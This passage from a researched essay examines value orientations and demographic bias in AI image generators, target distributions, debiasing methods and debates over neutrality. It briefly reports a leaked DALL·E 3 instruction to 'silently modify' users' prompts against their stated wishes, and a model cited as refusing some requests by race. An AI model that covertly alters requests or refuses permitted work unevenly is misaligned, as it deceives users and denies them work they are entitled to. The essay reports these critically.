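| Individualism | Personal autonomy | Duty to the group | −0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Achievement | Success and competition | Care and quality of life | −0.21 to −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.06 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Need for certainty | Tolerance of ambiguity | −0.07 to 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
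| Long-term orientation | Patience and adaptation | Quick returns and convention | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Indulgence | Free enjoyment | Restraint by norms and duties | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.80 |

The equality result is easy to see in the pictures. Given "a family setting the rules for their home", all six systems drew parents and children working out the rules together rather than a father announcing them.

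Lyu and colleagues conclude that the systems share a broad set of orientations, including individualism and care. The table supports this well for equality, long-term orientation and enjoyment, but much less for care, and the three commercial systems score close to zero on individualism. Their individualism scores all became negative when the researchers counted only evidence that all three judges accepted. The most widely used products may therefore have no clear leaning on individualism.

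This seems to conflict with De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, who describe the pictures in their study as individualistic. The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues counted people, whereas the judges in the other study were told not to treat separate or shared activity as proof of either orientation. Pictures of lone people do make company less visible, but they are poor evidence that personal freedom ranks above duty to others, since a woman shown alone in a kitchen may be cooking for her family.

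### Language and country

Writing the request in another language made little difference. When Lyu and colleagues switched from English to Chinese without naming a country, the typical score moved by 0.07, and none of the 36 scores (six systems on six dimensions) changed direction. The commercial systems' scores moved by similar amounts for Hindi and Thai.

Naming a country mattered more. With English prompts, replacing "the United States" with "China" raised the power-distance score by 0.31 on average and lowered individualism by 0.22. In one scenario, Nano Banana 2 drew a guest talking face to face with a host of higher status. For China, the guest bowed slightly and offered something with both hands to an older man. Most scores still leaned the same way for China, but generally less strongly. When the prompt named no country, the pictures were usually closer to the American ones than to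 the Chinese ones, especially with English prompts. Urman and colleagues found something similar in revised prompts.

Hofstede's country ratings can be used to test whether a score moves in the expected direction when the country changes, and the scores for power distance and individualism did. The ratings come from surveys and place countries relative to one another, so they do not indicate how many Chinese teachers out of 100 should be listening to a pupil. China's rating of 80 out of 100 for power distance, compared with 40 for the United States, therefore does not show that the Chinese pictures were still too egalitarian.

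### Can AI judges recognise a value?

Both studies depend on AI models to read the pictures, which was a fairly simple job in the study of 28,000 pictures. The researchers checked 100 of the descriptions by hand and found all valid, though 17 left out details. Two other image-reading models ranked the prompts by variety in nearly the same order. The number of scenes is less meaningful than the ranking, because software that divided the pictures into finer groups would have found more scenes.

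Recognising equality or restraint is harder. Lyu and colleagues had five students from their own laboratory check 20 pictures for two orientations on each of six dimensions, which made 240 decisions. None of the pictures came from GPT-Image-2 or MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. The AI judges agreed with the majority of the students on 80.4% of the decisions, but a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 60%, because the students found no evidence in 143 of the 240. Of the 97 orientations for which the students did find evidence, the AI judges recognised only 52.

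The missed cases would distort the scores mainly if one orientation were harder to see than its opposite, which is plausible. Enjoyment has obvious signs, such as laughter and music, while restraint may look like someone sitting quietly. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that opposite orientations may not be equally easy to draw or recognise. If so, some of the leaning towards enjoyment comes from the medium, and a human photographer's pictures of the same scenarios would show it too.

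The judges also had different standards. Given the same list of evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 37%, while the other two models accepted about 70%.

Even the direction of the results on uncertainty avoidance depends on the method. Under the procedure that involved examining each picture, five of the six systems leaned towards a need for certainty. The researchers also tried a simpler procedure, in which the AI models listed possible evidence from the scenario before anyone had seen a picture. Under that procedure, five systems leaned towards tolerating ambiguity. The students found evidence about uncertainty in ten cases. The simpler procedure detected none of them and the picture-based one detected five, so Lyu and colleagues prefer the picture-based procedure. Five out of ten is still a weak basis for a conclusion, and it seems best to treat this dimension as undecided.

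The dimensions themselves are also open to older doubts. Hofstede built the original ones from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Critics such as the management scholar Brendan McSweeney have objected that the staff of one company cannot represent a nation, and that a national average hides the differences between its people. The survey in Britain and India supports the second objection, since it found more variation within each country than between the two. The organisation that maintains the country scores revised those for individualism and long-term orientation as recently as 2023.

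This criticism mainly affects claims about countries. Someone who rejects the idea of a Chinese or American national character can still accept that pictures of families differ in how much say the children have. Whether a bow expresses hierarchy or just good manners is still a matter of interpretation, and viewers in different places may interpret it differently.

### Is a pattern in the pictures a value?

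Lyu and colleagues call their finding "visual value leakage" and write that an open prompt gives a generator room to convey its own values. Taken literally, this goes too far. A generator may draw friendly teachers, but it doesn't care about pupils, and nothing in the scores suggests that it would act on equality beyond the pictures it makes. In their limitations section, they describe the result more cautiously, as the orientations that pictures express under a particular set of criteria.

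Neither study examined what the developers intended, so it is unclear whether the pattern is an embodied value in van de Poel's sense. It is one in Klenk's sense, at least weakly, because a picture of an equal classroom is the easiest kind to get.

Much of this has a fairly ordinary explanation. Stock-photo agencies, a common source of training pictures, sell to advertisers and companies that want cheerful people getting along, so their collections would contain plenty of suited men at desks, women on beaches and parents smiling at their children. Later tuning towards pictures that raters like could strengthen the effect. Prompt revision can also add to it. HiDream's rewriting step, for example, turned a choice between a family celebration and a personal plan into a joyful person on a mountain summit. None of these causes requires the model to have convictions, though nobody has yet separated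 them.

The two studies support different conclusions about values. A model that always draws success as office work depicts success narrowly, but this does not mean it ranks success above care. The equality scores are closer to evidence of a ranking, because both orientations fit the request and one appears far more often.

### Do viewers take up what they see?

Patterns in pictures matter more if they change what people think. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether viewers notice the orientations the AI judges found. The available experiments deal with simpler patterns, such as who is shown in which job.

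Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. The experiment, with 100 participants, then had three stages:

1. Participants saw photographs of six people at a time: a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman. They chose the one most likely to be a financial manager, and did this 100 times.
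2. They looked at the generated financial managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds. A control group looked at fractals (abstract geometric patterns) instead.
3. They repeated the first task.

After seeing the generated pictures, participants chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13. Glickman and Sharot report finding the effect again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task.

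There is reasonable evidence of an effect, but its size and meaning are uncertain. Participants knew that the generated pictures showed financial managers and then answered the same question as before, so some may have repeated what they had just seen without changing their view of the profession. The control group saw fractals, which shows only that doing the task twice did not cause the change. A group that saw a balanced set of financial managers would have shown whether the lopsided mix caused it. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

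Another of their experiments suggests that repeated exposure to a biased system can make people more biased. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. A neural network trained on slightly biased human answers answered "sad" 65% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. New participants gave their own answer to each group of faces and then saw the network's. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they saw any of the network's answers to 61.4% in the last round. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate. Pictures that reflected the real workforce might correct mistaken beliefs in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

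Pictures can have such effects without any AI. In 2024 Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues studied online images that were not AI-generated, such as those from search engines. According to Balestri's summary, gender bias on Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb was stronger in images than in the accompanying text. Alvero and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that online images shape viewers' beliefs. A person who sees mostly male doctors in search results may therefore learn much the same thing as someone who sees them in generated pictures. The generator's influence would depend on whether its pictures are more skewed than the photographs they replace, and on how many of them people see.

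Generated faces may also raise the standards by which viewers judge real people. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer-relations job. Depending on the group, the applications came with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces. The researchers had picked generated faces that people found highly attractive. Every group also assessed the same set of applicants with photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the generated faces rated these applicants as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job, and recommended fewer of them for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

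Here the pictures harmed people they did not depict, and the applicants could not have known why they did worse. Using very attractive faces probably produced a larger effect than a random sample of generated faces would have. Participants were also judging a simulated application, whereas an employer with a real vacancy would have more information about each applicant and more reason to look past the photograph.

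## Whom should a generator draw when the request does not say?

A developer who wants a generator to stop drawing mostly male doctors has to decide what it should draw instead. This means choosing a *target distribution*, the mix of people that should appear across many images made from the same open request. The main options are to follow the training data, match real statistics, show groups equally, match the user's country, show a fairer world, or ask the user.

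In this section's example, a user in an area where 88% of nurses are women asks for an image of "a nurse". That figure is invented, as are the other figures about nurses below, except those from studies.

### Why one picture cannot represent a mix

A single picture of a nurse can show either a woman or a man without being wrong, because the nurse is not a real person. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make the same point about invented characters in text in *Who Should Be Generated?*. An imbalance can appear only across many outputs.

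Judging pictures one at a time can even mislead a developer. Suppose the aim is for each picture to match the sex of a randomly chosen local nurse as often as possible. A generator that always draws a woman succeeds 88% of the time. One that draws women 88% of the time and men 12% of the time succeeds less often:

0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79

The best rule for a single picture is therefore to draw the most likely case every time. Each picture of a nurse is then plausible on its own, but 100% of them show women.

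Small sets of pictures have a similar problem. If a generator draws four nurses independently, the chance that all four are women is

- 0.88⁴ ≈ 60% when women make up 88% of its nurses
- 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% when they make up half.

A user who gets four women can't tell whether the generator matches the local workforce or never draws men. An auditor needs about 160 pictures to measure a share of women near 88% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

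### Which population counts?

All of these (invented) figures could be accurate at once:

| Reference population | Women |
|---|---|
| Nurses in the training pictures | 95% |
| Nurses working in the area | 88% |
| Student nurses in the area | 80% |
| Nurses in a neighbouring country | 70% |
| Adults living in the area | 51% |

A generator that draws nurses as women 80% of the time shows too few women by the standard in the second row and too many by the standard in the last. Which row to use depends on what the pictures are for, so further counting won't settle it. Working nurses are the natural standard if the pictures should describe the profession as it is, while local adults make more sense if the pictures should treat everyone in the area as a possible nurse.

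Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent an American chief executive, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of residents, and equal shares would make them 50.0%. The models produced too many women by all three standards, but the excess is largest when measured against the share of chief executives.

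They argue that the generator should draw from the country's residents. The phrase "in the United States" covers everyone who lives there, so leaving some of them out needs a justification. There is no similar reason to default to the people who now hold the job, because barriers and discrimination helped determine who they are. A developer could still use workforce figures, but would first have to justify reproducing the workforce, as someone building a labour-market simulation could.

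This argument depends on seeing a picture as a chance to appear in a role. Someone who sees it as information about nurses would start with the makeup of the nursing workforce. Zheng and colleagues accept that others may reject their premises and ask only that evaluators defend whichever target they use. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research on image models and found that researchers largely do not defend their targets.

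### Following the training data

A developer who does not adjust the mix of people a generator produces adds no opinion of its own about who should be shown as a nurse, and does not have to build anything extra. The pictures also draw on what a very large number of people chose to photograph and publish.

But shops, captions and filters affect who appears in the training pictures, so the pictures are not a neutral record of the world. Image models also tend to exaggerate the patterns they learn. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri and others in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only about 10% of the generated ones. If something similar happened with nurses, men could go from 5% of the nurses in the training pictures to almost none of the generated ones. A developer who wanted the output to match the training data would therefore have to correct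 the model.

### Matching real statistics

The best argument for matching statistics is that people learn from pictures. A schoolchild who sees a few hundred generated nurses would learn roughly who does the job. Outsiders can also check the result against a published figure.

This target would change current pictures a good deal, though it may sound conservative. For *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 100 pictures for each of 12 occupations. Women appeared in 95 of the pictures of nurses but only two of the pictures of software developers. In the United States, 20.3% of software developers are women, so matching that statistic would multiply their share of the pictures by about ten.

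A target based on real-world statistics fails where none exist, as for "a happy person", and is dangerous where the statistics measure something else. Arrest records, for example, cover only the people police caught, so using them to choose the ethnicity of "a thief" would reproduce any bias in policing. Matching statistics can also perpetuate past exclusion. In a country that barred women from a profession, the target share of women in images of that profession would be zero.

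A developer also has to specify how closely the generated images must match the chosen ideal. Smith and colleagues found that studies commonly name an ideal without setting a pass mark. They cite an audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce figures.

Even a clear score can fail to show which racial groups a model under-represents. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* reports almost the same average distance from the US census for Flux Schnell (0.310) and Imagen-4 Fast (0.312), which means about 31% of each model's pictures would have to show someone from a different racial group to match the census. Yet Imagen-4 Fast over-represented white people far more than the other models did.

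### Showing groups equally

If a generator draws men and women in equal shares, half the nurses it draws are men. This target needs no statistics, so it also works for requests like "a happy person", and who appears does not depend on past hiring. The images show viewers that anyone might be a nurse.

However, giving each group an equal share of the pictures can give individuals unequal shares. If 12 of every 100 local nurses are men and half the pictures of nurses show men, each male nurse gets about seven times as much representation as each female nurse (88 / 12 ≈ 7.3).

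Zheng and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how the groups are divided. If the list has three ethnic groups, each gets a third of the pictures. If one of them is split in two, each group on the new list gets a quarter, so the people in the split group now get half the pictures between them. OpenAI's equal-probability instruction of 2023 had this weakness, because its examples listed both "Caucasian" and "White".

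Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters by scoring the same set of invented characters against resident populations and then against equal shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a typical request changed by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the language model. These tests covered race, religion and sexual orientation, where group sizes differ much more than they do for sex.

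A developer can meet the target and still treat a group badly. For example, half the nurses in the images could be men, with every man giving instructions and every woman carrying a tray.

### Matching the user's country

A generator that uses one mix of people for the whole world will suit some countries badly. It could instead match the mix to the user's country. If 70% of nurses in a country are women, users there could get images in which 70% of nurses are women, with local uniforms and faces. This would also weaken the American default that audits keep finding.

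A user's location is a poor guide to what an image is for, though. A designer in Norway may be making a leaflet for a clinic in Kenya, and a family that has moved abroad may want pictures of the country it left. A national average can also be wrong for a particular city. Even when the country is known, the developer must still choose which of its people to count, and the figure for the user's own area can be 88% or 51% depending on that choice.

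### Showing a fairer world

Some people think developers should aim for something better than present conditions. *Defining and Designing an Ethical Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers have a moral obligation to protect social equality and reduce stereotypes. If pictures affect what people expect, showing more male nurses might help boys consider nursing.

Sim and colleagues tested part of this idea on 1,881 Americans in three studies. Some participants saw only pictures that reversed the stereotype, such as four male nurses or four female physicists. Others saw only objects, such as books. Everyone then took a test that compared how quickly they linked brilliance with men and with women. A higher score means a stronger link with men.

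In the first study, the reversed pictures lowered the average score from 0.20 to 0.10. In the second, people scored 0.15 after seeing objects and 0.11 after seeing reversed pictures, a difference that could be chance, although people who saw no pictures scored higher, at 0.18. In the third, the reversed pictures made no clear difference (0.14 and 0.17). Balanced pictures had no clear effect in either study that included them, and stereotypical pictures did not raise the score. The benefit is therefore uncertain, and the only mix that sometimes produced it was a complete reversal, which few people would accept as a default.

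It is also unclear what a fairer nursing profession would look like. One developer might make 60% of the nurses women, to suggest that caring is not women's work. Another might keep the share at 88% and show more of the women in charge. Either choice could mislead viewers into thinking that the profession is already fair and nothing needs to change.

### Asking the user

If people disagree about the target, a developer could let each user choose one. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that does this:

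1. The user picks a target, such as equal shares, American statistics, worldwide statistics or a mix of their own.
2. If the target needs statistics, a language model supplies them, with sources and a confidence score.
3. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the groups in proportion.
4. Software measures the skin tones in the finished pictures.

In tests with 36 prompts on four image models, skin tones moved toward the chosen target. The match is loose when the target comes from official statistics, because those count people by racial category, and people in one category can have very different skin tones.

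Dividing the pictures between women and men in advance removes the luck of independent draws. For 25 nurses at 88% women, the system would request 22 women and three men. This method does not work for small sets, because Nizam and Davis round to whole pictures. For four nurses, 88% is 3.52 women, which always rounds to four women and no men.

Asking users whom to draw works well when they want one picture and have a preference. Many users will not want to answer a question about demographics before getting a picture of a nurse, so the developer still has to choose a default for those who skip it. Nizam and Davis used worldwide statistics where the language model could find them and equal shares of six skin types where it could not. Users can also choose a prejudiced demographic mix, and the people depicted have no say in that choice.

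### What OpenAI measured, and then stopped reporting

In March 2025 OpenAI published figures on the people its new GPT-4o image generator drew for open requests such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". These are the results for prompts about one person:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
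| Prompts that gave more than one racial group in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI defined success by variety. It wanted more prompts to produce a mix, as in the last two rows, and it wanted higher *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the pictures divide among groups. For two groups, where p is the share of one of them,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if every nurse is a woman, about 0.53 if 88% are, and 1 if half are. OpenAI wrote that there was no single "correct" balance and that it did not expect either extreme, but it also planned to keep raising both measures. By that standard, moving from 88% women to 50% would be an improvement, even though OpenAI had not adopted equal shares as a target.

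The other measure is much easier to satisfy. A generator that drew women 88% of the time would produce at least one man in 20 tries with a probability of

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

GPT-4o drew people of both sexes for only 46% of the prompts, so many of its defaults must have been far more lopsided than nursing is in the example.

OpenAI conceded that its choices might not match the population of any particular culture or region. It eventually wanted to fit open requests more closely to each user's location. It also checked that the system did not add variety to requests that call for one group, such as "the founding fathers", and 97% of the pictures for those requests showed the expected people.

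OpenAI's later system cards, for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026), cover safety tests, biological risks and ways of marking a picture as AI-generated, but give no figures for sex, race or skin tone. OpenAI may still measure these internally, but the public can't tell whether the 79% has gone up or down.

Outside audits fill only part of the gap, and they use their own targets. *EmergencyBias* compared images from seven models against an even mix. On gender, GPT-Image-1.5, an earlier OpenAI model, departed from that mix about as far as the average model (28.3, compared with 29.4).

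### Changing the model to reach a target

Adding words to the prompt takes little work but does not change the model's own associations. *Fairness tuning* changes the model instead. Smith and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Shen and others that trains a small set of additional parameters and penalises the gap between the mix of people the model draws and a target mix. If the model drew 50 women in a batch of 50 nurses and the target was 88% women, training would push it towards 44 women and six men.

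*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives an example of the effect of such tuning. For the prompt "bookkeeper", the open-weight model FLUX.1-dev drew 13 women and three men, of whom software classed 12 as white and four as Latino. After tuning, it drew nine men and seven women, of whom seven were classed as white, three as Asian, three as Latino, two as Black and one as Indian. This example compares only one set of 16 pictures before and after tuning, so it can't establish how large the effect usually is.

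The researchers tested whether tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a variety of people made it add people nobody asked for. They used 80 prompts for things like landscapes and empty rooms. A person appeared in 1.6% of the tuned model's pictures and 2.2% of the original's, and the scores for picture quality hardly changed.

### Steering during generation

A developer can also leave the model's parameters alone and adjust its calculations while it draws. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues did this to get more varied scenes. Several methods from 2026 apply the idea to demographics:

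- Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the numbers that represent the prompt. They make one broad change early on and then smaller corrections as the noise clears, using CLIP to check progress.
- *EquiSteer* (2026) changes the cross-attention layers, which connect the words to parts of the picture.
- *FairFlow* (2026) learns small adjustments for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which takes some training but leaves the original model intact.
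- *Debias Anything* (2026) uses pairs of sentences to define the direction of change, so a developer does not need a collection of pictures labelled by sex or race.

Reducing bias usually makes the pictures worse. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) compared several methods and found that fine-tuning and one kind of editing reduced bias but lowered image quality. Its own steering method reached a gender discrepancy of 0.087 and a score of 122.08 on FID, a standard measure of image quality (lower is better for both). The method worked much better when applied after the layers that relate parts of the picture to each other than after the cross-attention layers. *EquiSteer* reports good results from cross-attention with a different technique, so where best to steer is still an open question.

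Another drawback, which Smith and colleagues note, is that calculating a correction at every step makes generation significantly slower. This matters to a company that generates billions of pictures a week.

These results come mostly from researchers testing their own methods on open-weight models, some of them several years old. Smith and colleagues found no standard test for comparing the methods, and no public code for some important ones. *FairFlow* and many others also aim for balanced groups, so the trade-offs may differ for a target such as 88%. The evidence shows that developers can change the mix of people a lot without ruining the pictures, but not how large the trade-offs would be in a current commercial product.

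### What users say they want

In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans how many out of ten people in various roles are men or women. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of ten people in one role, such as nurse, chief executive or thief. The number of women ranged from zero to ten across the pictures, and participants chose the mix they found appropriate.

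Their choices stayed close to their beliefs about reality. On average they thought that 76% of nurses were women and preferred a picture about ten percentage points nearer to an even split. Across all six roles, the answers included these patterns:

- 26% chose exactly the mix they believed to be real.
- 14% chose ten people of the more common sex, although they knew that the other sex also did the job.
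- 12% wanted the less common sex in the majority.
- 5% wanted an even split.

Most of the others chose something near their estimate. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

These participants wanted the pictures to match reality as they perceived it. If 88% of nurses were women, an accurate set of pictures would look too female to someone who believes the figure is 76%. What people see can also change their beliefs, so a generator that has shaped its users' expectations may later seem to meet them.

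Sim and colleagues found more support for equal shares. In their third study, participants had to pick one policy for pictures of occupations. Of these participants, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32.4% chose equal numbers and 18.3% chose "it doesn't matter". Only 4% chose to show more women in order to reduce inequality, and 1.3% chose to exaggerate existing gaps.

Wording probably explains some of the large gap between 5% and 32.4% in these two surveys of Americans on the same subject. "Equal numbers of women and men" sounds attractive as a general policy, but Richter and colleagues asked people to pick an actual picture of ten nurses or ten thieves. Women's preferences also shifted during the study by Sim and colleagues. Most who had seen only objects preferred accuracy, but those who had just seen balanced or reversed pictures leaned towards equal numbers. Men preferred accuracy whatever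 they had seen.

Both surveys therefore suggest that people prefer images that reflect real proportions to images of a fairer world, but neither shows a fixed public opinion about equal shares. The surveys covered only sex, so they provide little evidence about ethnicity. Richter and colleagues add that preferences cannot decide what is ethically right, and that designers who depart from them should say so openly.

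### What the people in the pictures want

People who request images and people from the groups depicted can want different things. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) found that users often thought stereotypical pictures were closer to what they expected. But people from the groups depicted tend to notice what is missing. In interviews for *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), women who looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" from a given country saw mostly male faces and did not recognise themselves.

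People often object to how a group is portrayed, and a target for how many of its members appear would not fix that. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which disabled people assessed generated pictures. The pictures often showed disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users, and sometimes the equipment was more prominent than the person. A generator could include the right number of disabled nurses and still show them all as sad wheelchair users.

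Each organisation in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* expressed its wishes by assembling a library of 400 real photographs, grouped under themes its members cared about, such as education or employment. The researchers considered scoring different qualities separately, but the raters could not consistently tell good representation from good image quality, so they gave each picture one overall score.

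*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), a study with 59 people from 19 countries, found disagreement within communities as well as between them. Workshop participants concluded that only members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. That would exclude some bad judges, but a developer who asks two Nigerians about a picture of a Lagos nurse may still get different answers.

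## Is it wrong to steer pictures towards chosen values?

Developers steer pictures when they set a target distribution, reward attractive faces or tell a language model how to revise prompts. Critics object for different reasons, and answering one objection often does not answer the others. The objections concern what companies do to users, viewers and the people depicted, so they matter whether or not an artefact can strictly have values.

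### Should developers aim to be neutral?

The US government demands neutrality from its suppliers. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies that any language models they buy must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Its first example of a failure is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the budget director, Russell Vought (2025), tells agencies to draw on the same guidance "where practicable" when they buy image tools. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued instructions for its own contracts.

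The idea also appeals to people who dislike the order. Users disagree about family, religion and what makes a good life, and nobody has authorised a software company to settle these questions for them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that it is hard to know which view is best, so a company that favours one may choose the wrong one.

When Pichai promised unbiased products after the Gemini episode, he did not say what "unbiased" meant. The philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes three meanings in *Liberal Neutrality*. He writes about governments, but the distinctions also apply to AI image generators.

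- *Neutral effects.* A policy is neutral if it makes no way of life more or less successful than its rivals. Almost nothing passes this test. Even basic liberties make it harder for unpopular ways of life to keep their members. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract such effects. An image generator can't be neutral in this sense either, because any picture of a family dinner shows one kind of family and leaves out the rest.
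- *Neutral reasons.* A policy is neutral if it does not rest on the judgement that one way of life is better. A developer could achieve this, but it allows too much. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church only because it will make the state more effective, with no opinion on whether its teachings are true. Similarly, a company could reward attractive faces only because they sell. It would have made no judgement about beauty, and plain people would still disappear from its pictures.
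- *Equal treatment.* A policy is neutral if it accommodates rival ways of life equally. This is Patten's own proposal. His example is a town that opens a field to any team sport. Softball and cricket players get the same right to book it, even if there are too few cricketers to make up a game.

An image generator could provide mostly equal treatment when users say what they want. It could accept "a Baptist wedding" and "a humanist wedding" under the same rules and follow both faithfully. It could also handle the same prompt in the same way whoever sends it, which Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. Developers can test for both by changing one word of the prompt, or one fact about the user, and comparing the results. The executive order describes a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is unequal treatment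 on any view of diversity.

The cricketers' problem remains, though. A generator might accept a request for a Yoruba wedding but draw it badly because it learned from few such pictures. Patten suggests that a town that builds a skateboard park should also provide facilities such as skating rinks and swimming pools for people with other tastes. A developer could likewise collect more pictures of the traditions its model draws worst. But it is unclear whether equal treatment would then mean equal spending, equal numbers of pictures or equal quality. De Vries (2020) argues that trying to even out the advantages of different ways of life fails to respect citizens as moral equals.

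Open requests, such as "a wedding", are harder still because one picture cannot show every kind of wedding. The generator could choose a kind by lottery, a method De Vries accepts in limited conditions. Several kinds would then have a chance of appearing over many pictures, but someone would still have to decide which kinds to include and how likely each should be.

Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he does not extend it to ways of life that deny other people the same freedom, so a filter against sexual pictures of children does not breach it. He also thinks the duty binds governments in a way that it does not bind individuals. A company falls between the two. It cannot tax or imprison anyone, and Fisher and colleagues note that American courts protect companies' decisions about content as a form of speech. But a generator that produces billions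 of pictures a week has far more influence than a single illustrator, so its developer has more reason to treat users' outlooks evenly.

### If nothing is neutral, is any steering acceptable?

Defenders of steering often reply that neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues agree, arguing that the political middle is also a position and that doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. This seems right for image generators, since a developer who leaves the training data alone still shows users a particular mix of people.

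Having a default is therefore not in itself a fault, but not every default is equally good. A developer who put the governing party's posters in the background of every street scene could not defend this by saying that every street has something in the background. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so one can still ask which of two options is more neutral. A developer who chooses the less neutral option needs a reason for that particular change. OpenAI had one when it reweighted its training pictures, because it was repairing damage from its own filter.

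The executive order is itself only partly neutral. It names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. It also forbids only judgements that developers encode *intentionally*. A generator that drew almost all chief executives as men because of its training data could pass, while an instruction to correct this might count as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* objects that the terms are so vague developers will have to guess what the president would consider "woke". However, the order covers only what the government buys, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate private products.

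### Changing a request without telling the user

The order makes an exception for judgements that the user asked for or can readily see. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. So even a government hostile to this kind of steering accepts some of it when it is disclosed.

Steering is easier to resent when it is secret. A company may decide that a different picture would be better than the one someone asked for, and not tell them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces an instruction for the language model to "silently modify" descriptions of real people, even when the user had asked for the prompt to stay unchanged.

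*Beyond Safety*, by Fiannaca, Bennett and two colleagues at Google, makes a broader case against deciding on users' behalf. The researchers work with disabled people, including some who speak through devices that complete their sentences. Filters meant to block offensive language stop these users from swearing or talking about smoking. The paper argues that when designers decide which risks are acceptable, they deny users the dignity of deciding for themselves, and that others have long treated disabled people like children. One rule also may not suit everybody. Blind Americans from minority backgrounds did not want software to guess strangers' gender, in case it guessed wrongly, but blind women in India did, because approaching an unknown man could be unsafe.

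Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, tested how hidden changes feel to users. Each of 29 students chose a subject, such as "a gun owner", and made a collage of ten pictures with a plain generator. They then tried to improve it with three other versions:

- The *diversity* version rewrote prompts using the instruction that had reportedly leaked from DALL·E 3.
- The *suggestion* version offered more detailed prompts for the user to choose from.
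- The *agonistic* version, named after a theory of democracy that values open conflict, searched Wikipedia for disputes about the subject. It then offered several competing readings with reasons, and the user picked one.

Participants felt less in control with the diversity version than with the plain generator. Of those who compared them, 86% ranked the agonistic version above the diversity version for control. The diversity version was also bad at promoting diversity. Participants gave diversity as a reason for 28% of the pictures they added with it, which was slightly less often than with the plain generator and well below the 48% for the agonistic version. One participant had pictured white men signing the American Declaration of Independence, but realised that many countries have such a declaration after the agonistic version presented Haiti's.

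The study was small, and the researchers had designed the version that did best. Participants were also working on subjects they had chosen and thought about, so they may have minded interference more than someone who wants a quick picture for a slide would.

Three remedies could answer the complaint: disclosure, obedience to explicit instructions and an off switch.

Disclosure means showing users the revised prompt, or at least telling them that the generator revised it. This removes the deception and lets users object, but the picture can still influence them. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased language models sway people who know about the bias. Conitzer and Leben point out that publishing the instructions against helping with crimes may make them easier to evade. They favour openness for most other rules, partly because companies that can see each other's safety practices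 have less reason to fear that rivals are dropping them to gain an advantage.

Following the user's request matters most when the request is specific. If a user asks for "four white men" and the request breaks no rule, the generator should draw them. A user who asks only for "a doctor" may have no preference about the doctor's ethnicity, so choosing one for the picture does not go against the request.

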